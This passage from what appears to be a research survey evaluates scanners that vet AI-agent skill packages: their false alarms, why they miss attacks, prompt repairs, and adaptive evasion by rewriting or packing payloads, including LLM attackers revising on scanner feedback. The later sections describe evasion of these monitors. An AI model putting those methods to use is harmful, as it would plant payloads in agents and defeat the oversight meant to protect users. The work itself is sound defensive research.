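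At this prevalence, most alarms come from benign packages, so a small error in the estimated false-positive rate changes the estimated precision a lot. VirusTotal's 0.1% false-positive rate is based on four false alarms among 4,000 skills. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%, which would put precision anywhere from 47% down to 12%.

A smaller sample leaves even more uncertainty about the false-positive rate. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a detector called SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.4%. At that rate, with the detector's recall of 92.6%, precision on the example hub would be about 10%. Showing that a false-positive rate is below 0.15% requires testing about 2,000 benign packages without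 a false alarm.

The choice of benign packages matters as well as their number. SkillFortify's benign skills were written to contain no malicious behaviour, so they may include few of the honest but suspicious-looking skills found on a hub. VirusTotal had helped to screen the benign skills it was later tested on. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected VirusTotal's results for 12,213 ClawHub skills in March 2026 and counted 36.2% as failures. That count probably includes results that were only suspicious. If a hub treated every failure as an alarm, VirusTotal's precision would be below 0.5% at a prevalence of 0.16%, even with perfect recall.

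False alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of honest package. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, which its maintainers scan with Cisco's scanner and a language model. The scanner did not mark 16 skills as safe. Of its 34 critical findings, 28 came from three rules that react when a package both contacts the network and reads an environment variable, where programs often keep passwords. A skill that logs in to its own online service does both. The maintainers had checked all 33 critical findings from an earlier scan and concluded that none was valid. They were judging their own library, but the pattern is easy to verify.

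A hub's false-positive rate is therefore an average over the kinds of benign package it holds:

f = sum over kinds of (share of benign packages × false-positive rate for that kind)

Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, but in only 12% to 16% of skills from their other sources. Because the mix of packages differs between hubs, a rate measured on one hub may be wrong for another, even if the detector treats each kind of package the same way on both.

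### What the hubs' own scans show

Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from ClawHub and obtained usable results for 84,560 from SkillSpector and 83,473 from AI-Infra-Guard. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of its 84,560, or about 38,700 skills.

| Share of ClawHub skills with at least one finding | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low or above | 91.4% | 55.2% |
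| Rated high or above | 50.4% | 28.0% |

If 0.16% of these skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught them all, about one in 290 of its recommendations against installing would be right. The prevalence on ClawHub may well be higher, but even if 11.9% of its skills were malicious, as in Koi's first audit, SkillSpector would still be advising against at least 38% of the benign ones. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, its false-positive rate was between 7% and 22%, depending on the model.

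Part of the gap comes from the careless and unclear skills that those tests left out. SkillSpector also looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so some of its warnings may be useful to a package's author even though the package is not an attack. A user who reads "do not install" cannot tell whether the package is malicious or only has a weakness.

Requiring several scanners to agree leaves far fewer alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh: the hub's three scanners, Cisco's, and their own analyser based on GPT-5.3.

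| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

At least one of the five scanners flagged 31% of the skills, but all five agreed on only 33 (0.12%). That share is close to the prevalence Liu and colleagues found on other hubs, but the resemblance means little because nobody established how many of the 33 were malicious or how many attacks the scanners missed.

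Judging whole repositories makes the false alarms worse. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of all skills, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with widely installed skills, the share was 61.4%. A company that blocks a repository over a single alarm will reject many large, well-known projects simply because they contain more skills.

### Checking a flagged skill against its repository

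Many skills belong to a larger software project, which may explain behaviour that looks suspicious in the skill alone. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether looking at the whole project could clear up false alarms. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had flagged as serious, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository containing it. They left out ClawHub, whose skills have no linked repository, and skills at the top level of a repository. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

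A language model then read excerpts from each skill, the project's README and up to three other files. It judged whether the skill matched the project's subject, code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked malicious. The researchers combined these judgements, weighted at 70%, with a score for the repository's age, activity and popularity. About 72% of the skills matched their project's subject at least moderately well.

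Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious. In these 15, the skill fits its project but the project looks suspicious. Because the percentage covers only flagged pairs, it is not an estimate of how many skills overall are malicious. The other 2,872 pairs could still include malicious skills, since this criterion misses a malicious skill added to an innocent project, and an attacker could also write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

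Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged them all benign. With so small a sample, up to about 18% could still be malicious. The study did not run the method on known malicious skills, so nobody knows how many real attacks it would clear by mistake.

The evidence supports using repository context to decide which alarms to examine first, but not to dismiss alarms automatically. Checking alarms this way is cheap enough for that purpose, at about one cent per pair, or a fifth of a cent when the provider can reuse parts of earlier prompts. Without that reuse, checking all 6,439 alarms from the skill-vetter example would cost about $62.

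### Setting a threshold

Suppose that a flagged package has probability q of being malicious, that letting a malicious package through costs M, and that acting on a benign one costs F. Acting is worthwhile when q × M exceeds (1 − q) × F, which means:

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any package with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious. Having a person read a safe package does much less harm than removing it, so a hub needs a low threshold for human review and a much higher one for automatic blocking.

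A detector's score or confidence usually does not equal this probability, especially if its makers tuned it on a test set where half the packages were malicious. As a practical alternative, the hub can run the detector on a random sample of its own packages, count the alarms at each threshold, and pick the lowest threshold that produces no more alarms than its reviewers can handle. It then measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of known attacks.

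Etteib and colleagues set a strict threshold for Locate-and-Judge because people would have to review every flag. The detector raised no false alarms in the laboratory but raised some on real hubs, so they recommend recalibrating as hubs change.

Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem. Yang and colleagues, who developed SkillGate, tested Cisco's scanner with a language model and counted only critical findings as alarms. Its false-positive rate was 0.73%, but it caught only 18% of the malicious files. Its precision was 71% on their test set, where one file in eleven was malicious, but would be below 4% at a prevalence of 0.16%.

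A detector can rank cases well and still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that watch an agent's actions for signs of an attack. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a random attack above a random harmless case 87.9% of the time. With attacks making up 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. Another detector ranked cases better but, with a threshold also meant to catch 80% of attacks, caught only 68% of new ones.

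### Ranking alarms and reviewing them

Alarms that two detectors agree on are worth reviewing first. In the scan by Etteib and colleagues, Locate-and-Judge and the judge that read whole skills both flagged 133 skills, including 59 confirmed attacks and only 3 clear false alarms. The 226 skills that only one method flagged included 72 attacks and 24 false alarms, so reviewers who checked only the shared alarms would miss more than half of the attacks found.

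The number of findings is a poor guide to whether a skill is malicious. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, Cisco's scanner without a model produced a median of one alert for malicious and benign skills alike. Severity is not a sufficient guide either. Liu and colleagues found that the most sophisticated malicious skills had a smaller share of high and critical weaknesses than the simplest ones (60% against 71%). The most sophisticated group had only ten skills, so the difference is uncertain, but it is a reason not to review only critical findings.

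Reviewers can save time by grouping alarms before they read them. The largest publisher in the survey by Liu and colleagues used the same 26 lines in all 85 of its malicious skills, so one careful review could cover most of what needs checking in the whole group. Reviewers can also group false alarms caused by a single faulty rule, though they still need to check quickly that the rule explains the alarm on each package. Within each group, it makes sense to start with the most-installed packages, because a mistake there affects the most people.

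Reviewers also need to find out what the detector misses. Adding known malicious packages to a private copy of the review queue tests the detector and the reviewers together, without exposing users to the attacks. This is more informative than reading a random sample of passed packages, because when 1 in 8,400 packages is malicious, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

### When users learn to ignore warnings

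Holzbauer and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms may confuse users and reduce their trust, but they did not study how users behave. If 2.3% of warnings are right, users have little reason to heed them, because someone who investigates ten has a 79% chance of finding only false alarms.

If users heed a share h of correct warnings, a detector with recall r stops only r × h of malicious installations. Skill-vetter has 93.0% recall, so it would stop 19% of them if users heeded one in five of its correct warnings. VirusTotal would stop more, 21.6%, if users heeded all of its warnings.

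A hub can keep warnings credible by showing "do not install" only after a second check has confirmed the danger. For less certain findings, it can state the specific action, such as "this skill uploads your spreadsheet to an outside address", and leave the user to judge it. The user can see that an upload is expected from an upload tool but is a sign that something is wrong in a skill they wanted only for summaries.

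## Finding out why a detector errs, and repairing it

A detector may miss a malicious package because it never read the harmful part, or because it let the package through after describing that part accurately in its log. These failures need different repairs, but recall does not distinguish them. Yang and colleagues examined the errors of the six detectors in their November 2026 study to find where each verdict went wrong. When detectors miss an attack, those that rely on static rules have mostly failed to recognise it, while those that use a model have usually recognised it but failed to act on it.

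### Tracing a miss through the log

Security researchers call the part of a package that does the harm its payload. In a skill, this can be a script or a single sentence. Anyone tracing a miss should first check that there is a payload at all, because 65 of the 3,178 misses in the study came from six skills with wrong labels. After that, four questions locate the failure:

1. Did the detector read the payload?
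2. Did it recognise the payload? A finding about some other risk in the same package does not count.
3. Did it rate the finding severely enough to block the package under its block rule?
4. Did the finding survive any later review?

The first question answered "no" shows which part of the detector needs repair. The final report is often not enough to answer these questions because it leaves out whatever a review stage removed, so the tester also needs the intermediate logs. With SkillSpector, the tester can instead scan the package again with the model switched off. If the rules alone block the package, the model's review let it through.

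One financial analysis skill contained an instruction to bias company valuations. AI-Infra-Guard detected the instruction but then dismissed it as a compliance issue. More rules or a more thorough reading would not have changed that verdict.

Other misses occur because the detector never receives the evidence. Cisco's skill-scanner, run with a model enabled, failed to report the payload in 66 cases. In 39 of them, the skill's instructions exceeded an input limit and never reached the model. Sometimes the evidence is not in the package text. Koc and colleagues found that no scanner had raised any signal for 24.3% of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious. The review had relied on the skills' origin, metadata and moderation history. Its verdicts are not ground truth, but changing a detector's prompt cannot help it use such information if it never receives it.

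### Where the misses happen

The next table is calculated from the study's counts. It leaves out mislabelled skills and a few skills whose payload was in files that the detector had excluded. The rows for detectors that use a model combine results from three backend models, so one skill can count up to three times.

| Detector | Misses | Payload not identified | Rated too low | Dismissed in review |
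|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | 812 | 99% | 1% | – |
| skillscan-security | 119 | 77% | 23% | – |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 560 | 76% | 24% | – |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 421 | 67% | 33% | – |
| skill-scanner with a model | 185 | 36% | 64% | – |
| SkillSpector with a model | 446 | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 12% | 7% | 81% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 10% | – | 90% |

The static detectors had 1,120 misses because no rule covered the malicious behaviour or a rule failed to match it. Another 482 misses came from instructions written in ordinary language. Developers can write more rules to reduce the first kind of miss, at the risk of more false alarms, but patterns are of little use against ordinary-language instructions.

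The detectors that use a model had already identified the payload in 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, so a model that is better at spotting attacks would fix only a minority of these misses. SkillSpector also instructs its model not to report the kinds of pattern assigned to its rules, so when a rule fails to match one of these patterns, neither the rules nor the model reports it.

These shares depend on the test set, and the order of the reasons below might change with other attacks. The recall figures for each dataset imply that about 162 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses were on the 95 malicious skills collected by Liu and colleagues, where one publisher's template dominates.

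### Why detectors dismiss attacks they have recognised

skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard between them dismissed a correct finding 475 times.

| Reason for dismissal | skill-vetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| No executable code supplied | 92 | 90 |
| Outside the detector's scope | – | 120 |
| No direct harm | 20 | 65 |
| Only a quality issue | 20 | – |
| Acceptable under conditions | 19 | – |
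| Judged legitimate | – | 20 |
| No reason given | – | 29 |

The most common reason was that the package contained no code to carry out the malicious instruction. This reasoning makes sense for ordinary software, where text in a manual does nothing, but an agent carries out the text in a skill. skill-vetter's instructions, written by spclaudehome in *Skill Vetter*, encourage the mistake because the only step marked mandatory is a "Code Review". An auditor who takes that heading literally will look for a malicious program and be less suspicious if there isn't one.

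The same step lists 14 warning signs, all of which concern network traffic, credentials, files, installed packages or the way code runs. None covers an instruction to mislead the user, so when skill-vetter found a skill that biased an agent's evaluations towards one vendor, it filed the problem under dishonest output, which it did not treat as grounds for rejection. Sentry's full mode did better on such attacks in the tests by Guo and colleagues. It caught more than 91% of every type of malicious behaviour, including biased or false information, but also raised many false alarms.

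AI-Infra-Guard's "out of scope" dismissals have a similar cause. It looks for exploitable vulnerabilities as well as malicious behaviour, and its review excludes questions of content, policy, development practice and outside components. That boundary is reasonable for a vulnerability report but too narrow for deciding whether to install a package, because the user suffers the harm whichever category it falls into.

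"No direct harm" means that the detector judged only the immediate step. In one case, skill-vetter identified that a configuration change could lead to tampered software later, but passed the skill because the change itself did no damage. Its instructions do not include checking for consequences beyond the current step.

Conditional acceptance comes from the report's format. The skill-vetter template offers a middle verdict, "install with caution", and the agent sometimes used it to recommend installing a skill on the condition that someone first remove the malicious part. In effect, it was judging a repaired version that did not exist. A person might read the condition and act on it, but an automated gate that blocks only on "do not install" will let the original skill through.

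The 20 findings judged legitimate include a prompt injection that AI-Infra-Guard dismissed because it treated SKILL.md as trusted. The 29 unexplained omissions show only that the final report does not have to account for every earlier finding.

### Why raising every severity fails

If a detector recognises an attack but rates it too low, raising the rating can also block benign skills, because they trigger the same findings. For example, skillscan-security flagged an upload of customer data as undeclared network access, but the finding had only medium severity and did not block the skill. That rule fired on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. On the example hub with 160 malicious packages among 100,000, making it a blocking rule would block about 29,250 benign packages while stopping at most 77 malicious ones.

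Counting alerts instead of rating them does not help either. In tests by Truong-Le and colleagues, the malware scanner OSS-Detect-Backdoor averaged 11.7 alerts on benign skills and 6.3 on malicious ones.

When severity is fixed for each type of action, such as contacting the network, it doesn't depend on whether the skill has a good reason for the action. Yang and colleagues recommend having a model decide whether each finding justifies blocking. That decision can also be wrong. SkillSpector missed 109 malicious skills that its rules would have blocked because its model let them through, mostly when the model was Qwen3.6.

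### What sets off false alarms

Yang and colleagues examined up to three findings for each benign skill that a detector blocked, and sorted the resulting 2,790 findings by cause.

| Cause of the false alarm | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local state | 36% |
| Code that looks exploitable | 19% |
| Mismatch between declared scope and behaviour | 12% |
| Instruction-like wording | 10% |
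| Installing software or running outside code | 9% |
| Incomplete inspection | 6% |
| Content that offends the model's safety policy | 3% |
| Concerns about dependencies | 3% |
| Apparent concealment | under 1% |

In the largest group, 47% of the findings concerned normal use of an online service. For example, one blocked skill makes phone calls for its user and logs in by sending its access key to the calling service that issued it. Another 39% involved local data, such as a skill reading its own settings, and the rest came from placeholders or chance word matches. Liu and colleagues point out that reading an environment variable can be ordinary configuration or theft. To tell which, a detector has to establish whose credential the variable holds, who receives it and whether the task requires that.

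skill-vetter's instructions don't ask for this consistently. Any request for credentials is on the list of reasons to reject a skill immediately, but a later table says that skills handling credentials need human approval. An auditing agent can obey either line. This may be part of the reason why skill-vetter blocked so many more benign skills with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6, though nobody has tested that explanation separately.

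The findings about exploitable code are even weaker evidence of malice. In 54% of them, the operation used only local inputs, and in 45% the detector had misread the code or text, for instance by mistaking an example in the documentation for a command. Only 1% involved input that an attacker could control, and those were weaknesses rather than attacks. Scope mismatches are harder to dismiss, because 43% were real. Authors overstate what their skills do or request more permissions than the skills need, but this is far more often poor documentation than malice.

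### When an instruction looks like an attack

Of the false alarms over instruction-like wording, 45% concerned instructions that served the skill's task, such as one telling the agent to move on to the next phase of its work without asking the user. Another 40% came from harmless uses of words such as "system" or "policy". The remaining 15% pointed to outside text that might influence the agent, which is a weakness in the skill but does not make its author an attacker.

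Whether the first kind is a false alarm depends on what the user wants to know. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied instructions that reduce human control over an agent, for example by letting it act without approval. They estimate that about one in seventeen English-language skills in public GitHub repositories contains such an instruction. Most of these instructions are there for convenience, and Sanko and Tian think that finding one should lead to a review rather than a verdict. A detector that blocks such a skill as malicious is wrong, but an organisation that requires approval for every consequential action would still want to know about the instruction.

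The researchers tested whether scanners could find instructions that loosen human control, using newer versions of Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners than Yang and colleagues had used. The test set held 400 short passages, 61 of which contained such instructions. With GPT-5.4 as the backend, the two scanners combined reached an F1 of 0.36. GPT-5.4 alone, prompted with the researchers' written definitions, reached 0.65. The comparison favours GPT-5.4 alone, because the labels followed the same definitions and neither scanner was built for this task. Still, the result shows that the model could recognise much of what the scanners missed when the prompt told it what to look for.

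Some of the scanners' flags were mistakes even allowing for their different aims. Depending on the scanner and mode, 13% to 29% of flags were on instructions that tighten human control, such as an order not to approve changes automatically. With the written definitions, the share was 4%. Adding safety rules to a skill can therefore make these scanners more likely to flag it.

### Incomplete inspection treated as guilt

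skill-vetter accounted for 107 of the 175 findings that blamed a skill for being hard to inspect. It objected when code was missing or when it could not open a file. Cisco's scanner has a rule that rates insufficient coverage as high severity, which is enough to block. Yang and colleagues also set aside 42 findings about unverified sources or reputation, because their test sets did not say who had published the skills.

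skill-vetter blocks some benign skills because their code is missing, and passes some malicious ones because they supply no code. Yang and colleagues advise treating such gaps as uncertainty, but a system with only two outcomes must still block or pass the package. A hub would need a third outcome, "not fully inspected", that holds the package until the author supplies the missing part or a person reviews it.

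### Repairing skill-vetter's prompt

To test whether their analysis could improve a detector, Yang and colleagues added two blocks of text to skill-vetter's instructions. The first forbids the auditor to drop an identified attack on the grounds that there is no code, it seems to be a quality problem, the harm comes later, or somebody could remove the dangerous part. It applies only after the auditor has identified an attack, so that it does not turn suspicions into findings. The second lists behaviour that is not malicious in itself, including intended authentication, installing packages the task needs from trusted repositories, and imperative wording, and requires evidence of actual harm before a rejection.

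They compared the original and new prompts on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills from each of MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench, none of which they had used in the error analysis. They also tested both prompts on 154 malicious and 112 benign skills from SkillSafetyBench, a source they had not used in the analysis. The figures are means over three runs, with the original prompt first.

| Test set | Model | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 |
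|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 | 0.878 → 0.905 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 | 0.784 → 0.950 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 | 0.867 → 0.933 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 2.7 | 0.952 → 0.966 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 53.0 → 15.0 | 0.846 → 0.946 |
| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.7 → 2.3 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
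| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 | 0.445 → 0.402 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 | 0.772 → 0.877 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.496 → 0.723 |

Mean F1 rose in eight of the nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points, and fell in the other. The gain was at least four times the standard deviation between runs for GPT-5.4 on all three sets and for DeepSeek-V4 on MalSkillBench. The other four gains, including the largest, and the loss are less certain, because they were only about one to two times that deviation.

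The reduction in false alarms is the more dependable improvement. False alarms fell in eight of the nine settings and stayed level in the other, which had almost none to begin with. The new prompt cut the share of benign skills that GPT-5.4 blocked in the first two sets from 40% to 8%. With Qwen3.6, the change in rates on those two sets would raise the share of correct alarms on the example hub from about 2.3% to 4%.

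Missed attacks increased in three settings, though by at most five skills. On SkillSafetyBench, even with the additions, skill-vetter missed 32 of the 154 attacks with GPT-5.4, 65 with DeepSeek-V4 and 114 with Qwen3.6. Yang and colleagues tested the two blocks only together, so their results can't show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect, or whether the exemptions in the second cause the extra misses. Anyone adopting the text should test the prompt with and without it on their own malicious and benign packages, using the model they intend to use.

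### Repairs in order of evidence

None of the following repairs has been shown to work against an attacker who knows about it, because they were tested only on packages that no attacker had revised.

1. Tell a reviewing agent which excuses not to accept and which ordinary behaviour not to punish. This has the best evidence, a before-and-after test on new skills with three models. It also has an obvious exposure to attackers, who can read the list of exemptions and make an attack resemble them.

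2. Have a model judge each suspicious action against the skill's purpose. When the researchers behind *MalSkills* removed this step from their detector, its false-positive rate rose from 5% to 49% and its recall fell from 92% to 82%, on 100 benign and 100 malicious skills. The remaining false alarms mostly involved installation steps, configuration and automation, and the misses involved malice that the documentation only implied. *SkillSentry* (2026) applies the same test to what a skill does when it runs, and wrongly blocked under 5% of benign skills on SkillTrustBench, where competing model-based detectors blocked 43% to 54%. Running the skill may not explain all of that gap, since skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 and its original prompt blocked only about 4% of benign skills from the same collection.

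3. Ask separate questions about separate risks, such as malice and loss of human control, and report the answers separately. The evidence is the experiment by Sanko and Tian, which covered only the second risk and one model.

4. Check a flagged skill against the software project it belongs to. The method of Holzbauer and colleagues cleared nearly all their alarms, but it still needs a test on known attacks, including ones that come with a harmless-looking project.

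5. Close the gaps that the error analysis exposed but nobody has yet tested a repair for. A detector could hold packages it has not fully read, let its model report every kind of attack, give a written reason for each finding it drops, and treat conditional acceptance as a refusal until someone meets the condition. Cisco's optional filter for false positives and its majority vote over repeated runs also belong here. Both can remove a correct finding along with the false ones, so a tester should count the attacks lost as well as the alarms saved.

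## Testing a detector against attackers who adapt

In published tests, attackers who could revise their packages got most of them past rule-based detectors. Detectors built on language models lost less accuracy, but they have also faced weaker attacks, so nobody knows how many packages a determined attacker could get past them. The accuracy figures given earlier come from unrevised packages, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector works when a publisher tests a malicious package against it before uploading.

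### Why revising a package works

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine skill scanners and found that each left some files or part of the text unread, to limit costs and false alarms. The agent may still open or run that material later. These gaps cause misses even when no attacker is trying to exploit them, as with the skills that exceeded the input limit of Cisco's scanner.

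An attacker can revise the text a detector reads without changing what the agent does in response. A rule that matches particular wording or code may miss the revised version. A language model is harder to mislead this way because it interprets meaning, but it judges each action against the package's stated purpose, which the attacker also writes.

Attackers can also learn from a detector's verdicts. If the detector is open source, they can run a private copy as often as they like without uploading their failed attempts to the hub, so limiting uploads does little to limit their testing. Keeping a detector's workings secret, as the remote services on skills.sh do, slows this learning, but publishers can still see whether a package passed.

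### What a sound test has to declare

A tester first has to state what the attacker knows about the detector. The attacker could know nothing, know its past verdicts, or know all of its rules, prompts and criteria for blocking. For an open-source detector, the only safe assumption is that the attacker knows all of its rules, prompts and criteria.

The test also needs a limit on queries and a description of what each query returns, because an attacker learns much more from a full report on every finding than from a yes or no. Publishing the bypass rate after each query helps too, since a rate that is still rising at the limit suggests that the attacker would have succeeded more often with more queries.

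Detectors that use a model need a further control, because their verdicts vary between runs. If a detector blocks an unchanged package with probability p on each scan, and the scans are independent, the chance that the package passes at least once in k scans is:

1 − pᵏ

If a detector has a 0.9 probability of catching a malicious package on each independent scan, it has a 41% chance of missing that package at least once in five scans. An attacker who changed nothing could therefore appear to have evaded the detector by adapting. The tester should resubmit some packages unchanged, as many times as the attacker may query the detector, and compare their evasion rate with that of the attacker's modified packages.

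The tester should then confirm that the revised packages still do harm. Suppose an attacker revises 80 blocked packages and 40 of them pass, but only 24 of those still carry out the attack when an agent uses them. The useful bypass rate is then 30% rather than 50%. Checking that certain text survived the revision takes less work than running the package, but it is weaker evidence, because an agent may never act on that text. The tester should also run the original packages, since the agent may have refused some of them even before revision.

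Finally, the tester should make the same kinds of changes to benign packages and measure how many the detector blocks. Otherwise a detector that blocks anything unusual will look robust. If the defender changes the detector in response to the attack, the tester should measure the false-positive rate again.

### Rules and models under the same attacks

In their July 2026 study, Ji and colleagues let the attacker read the scanners' rules, prompts and lists of exemptions, and rescan a skill after each change. They tested two classes of attack, rewriting and packing. Rewriting changes how the malicious content looks or is arranged but keeps its effect. Packing hides the content from the scanner at installation and restores it when an agent uses the skill.

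The first experiment used eight scanners and 1,613 wild skills from an archive of ClawHub. The researchers chose the skills by matching them against published lists of known threats. Labels made this way are poor for measuring recall, but their flaws matter less for a bypass rate, which counts only the skills that a scanner flagged before any change. Packing had a bypass rate of at least 96% on each of the six scanners that rely mainly on rules. Rewriting had a rate above 80% on five of them and 67.7% on the sixth.

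The other two scanners, Nova and Cisco's with a model, were slow to run, so the researchers tested them on a random sample of 100 skills. Packing bypassed both more than 90% of the time, and rewriting bypassed Cisco's 96% of the time. The small sample makes these figures less certain than the others. Even if Nova had flagged all 100 skills before they were altered, the 95% interval around its 90.1% would run from about 83% to 95%. Cisco's scanner raised at most 44 relevant findings on the unaltered sample, so the interval around its 96% is at least as wide as 86% to 99%. The eight scanners tested also don't include the only one of the nine surveyed that relies entirely on a language model.

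A second experiment directly compares rules with a model. Ji and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner in static mode alongside a simple LLM judge, a coding agent using a DeepSeek model, which was asked whether each skill was malicious. They used 622 wild skills from MalSkillBench, and 150 malicious and 50 benign skills from a synthetic benchmark. Each cell gives the share of skills that the detector flagged.

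| Skills | Detector | Original | Rewritten | Packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, malicious | Cisco, rules only | 98.6% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Wild, malicious | LLM judge | 84.1% | 79.4% | 56.6% |
| Synthetic, malicious | Cisco, rules only | 64.0% | 5.3% | 24.0% |
| Synthetic, malicious | LLM judge | 55.3% | 52.0% | 78.7% |
| Benign | Cisco, rules only | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Benign | LLM judge | 0% | 4% | 38% |

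The rules' near-perfect score on the wild skills fell almost to zero. The drop was this large partly because two accounts had published 81% of the wild collection, so a change that works on one template can carry over to hundreds of skills. The roughly 550 lost detections are therefore not independent successes for the attacker.

The judge did far better against rewriting, losing less than five percentage points. But the researchers had tuned the rewriting to Cisco's scanner, and their revision loop responded only to findings from rules. The 79.4% therefore measures the judge's performance against an attack aimed at a different detector. An attacker who revised packages against the judge itself could do better, and this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

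A third method, which another research group had published earlier, shows how much the choice of attack matters. On the synthetic skills, it raised the detection rate of Cisco's rules from 64.0% to 84.7% but lowered the judge's rate from 55.3% to 38.0%. Testing with this method alone would have made the rules look robust.

There is fairly good evidence that the altered skills still did harm. The researchers built an auditor that runs skills in a sandbox and judges what they do. It caught 83.8% of the rewritten wild skills and 90.5% of the packed ones, compared with 87.6% of the originals, so most of the altered skills must still have acted maliciously. The revision procedure also kept the pieces of text on which each attack depends, though this is a weaker check than running the skills. In a separate test on 87 ordinary benchmark tasks with two commercial coding agents, altered skills were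 no less useful than unaltered ones, so a user would probably not notice the change.

### Bypass rate and the fall in detection

Readers can easily confuse the bypass rate with the fall in detection, and the two can differ a lot. Let R₀ be recall before revision and R₁ recall afterwards. Let b be the bypass rate, and g the share of initially missed packages that the detector catches after revision. Then:

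R₁ = R₀ × (1 − b) + (1 − R₀) × g

If the detector never catches a revised package that it had missed before revision, g is zero and detection falls by R₀ × b. The same bypass rate then produces a smaller fall for a detector with a lower initial detection rate.

Cisco's rules illustrate this. On the wild skills, their detections fell from about 613 of 622 to 63, a drop of 88.5 percentage points. The bypass rate was between 90% and 91%, depending on how many of the 63 the rules had also caught before. On the synthetic skills, detections fell from 96 of 150 to 8, a drop of only 58.7 points, yet the bypass rate was at least 92%. The drop was smaller on the synthetic skills because the rules had detected a smaller share of them to begin with.

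Many skills may have escaped the LLM judge even though its detection rate fell only slightly. Its detections of wild skills went from about 523 to 494 after rewriting, a drop of 4.7 percentage points. If it had already caught all 494 before rewriting, the bypass rate (the share of originally detected skills that escaped) was 5.5%. But the judge had missed 99 skills at first. If it caught all of those after rewriting, then 128 of the original 523 escaped, a bypass rate of 24%. The actual rate is between these two figures. For packing, the same calculation gives a bypass rate between 33% and 52%, compared with a 27.5-point fall in detection.

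A test report can remove this uncertainty by giving four counts: packages caught both before and after revision, only before, only after, and never. Recall after revision is the right figure for estimating how many attacks will get through. The bypass rate is better for estimating the chance that an attacker whose package has been blocked will eventually succeed.

### When a detector reacts to the disguise

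On the synthetic skills, the judge caught 78.7% of malicious skills after packing, up from 55.3% before. It also flagged 38% of the benign skills that the researchers had packed in the same way, but none of those skills before packing, so much of the gain came from suspicion of the packing itself. Cisco's rules flagged 30% of the packed benign skills and only 24% of the packed malicious ones, so their flag on a packed skill was not evidence of malice.

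The measured rate was 38%, but with only 50 benign skills in each condition, the true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 52%. The increase from zero is still too large to be chance.

A hub could refuse all packed skills. That is defensible if few honest authors need packing, although Ji and colleagues warn that refusing packages with unreadable contents would also block legitimate ones. The tester should then count such blocks as enforcement of a packaging rule, because they don't show that the detector recognised an attack. The judge also wouldn't enforce such a rule reliably, since it passed 43% of the packed wild skills.

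### SkillMutator and attacks revised on feedback

In *SkillMutator*, Kim, Song and Shin (2026) built a benchmark in which a language model acts as the attacker. For each of 17 official Anthropic skills, the model analyzes what the skill does, chooses from 13 types of attack those that would blend in best, and inserts them so that the harm depends on instructions and code together. Three scanners then inspect the result: the rule-based Skill Security Scan, the commercial Snyk Agent Scan, and a scanner based on a language model. If any of them detects the attack, the attacking model receives the findings and tries again, up to five versions in all. It also has access to the patterns the rule-based scanner looks for.

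Three attacking models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4, produced 187 final packages. All three were also tested as detectors. The table gives the share of each attacking model's attacks that each detector caught.

| Attacking model (packages) | Skill Security Scan | Snyk Agent Scan | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (48) | 2.1% | 16.7% | 35.4% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
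| GPT-5.4-mini (63) | 6.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 71.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (76) | 7.9% | 9.2% | 23.7% | 79.0% | 86.8% |

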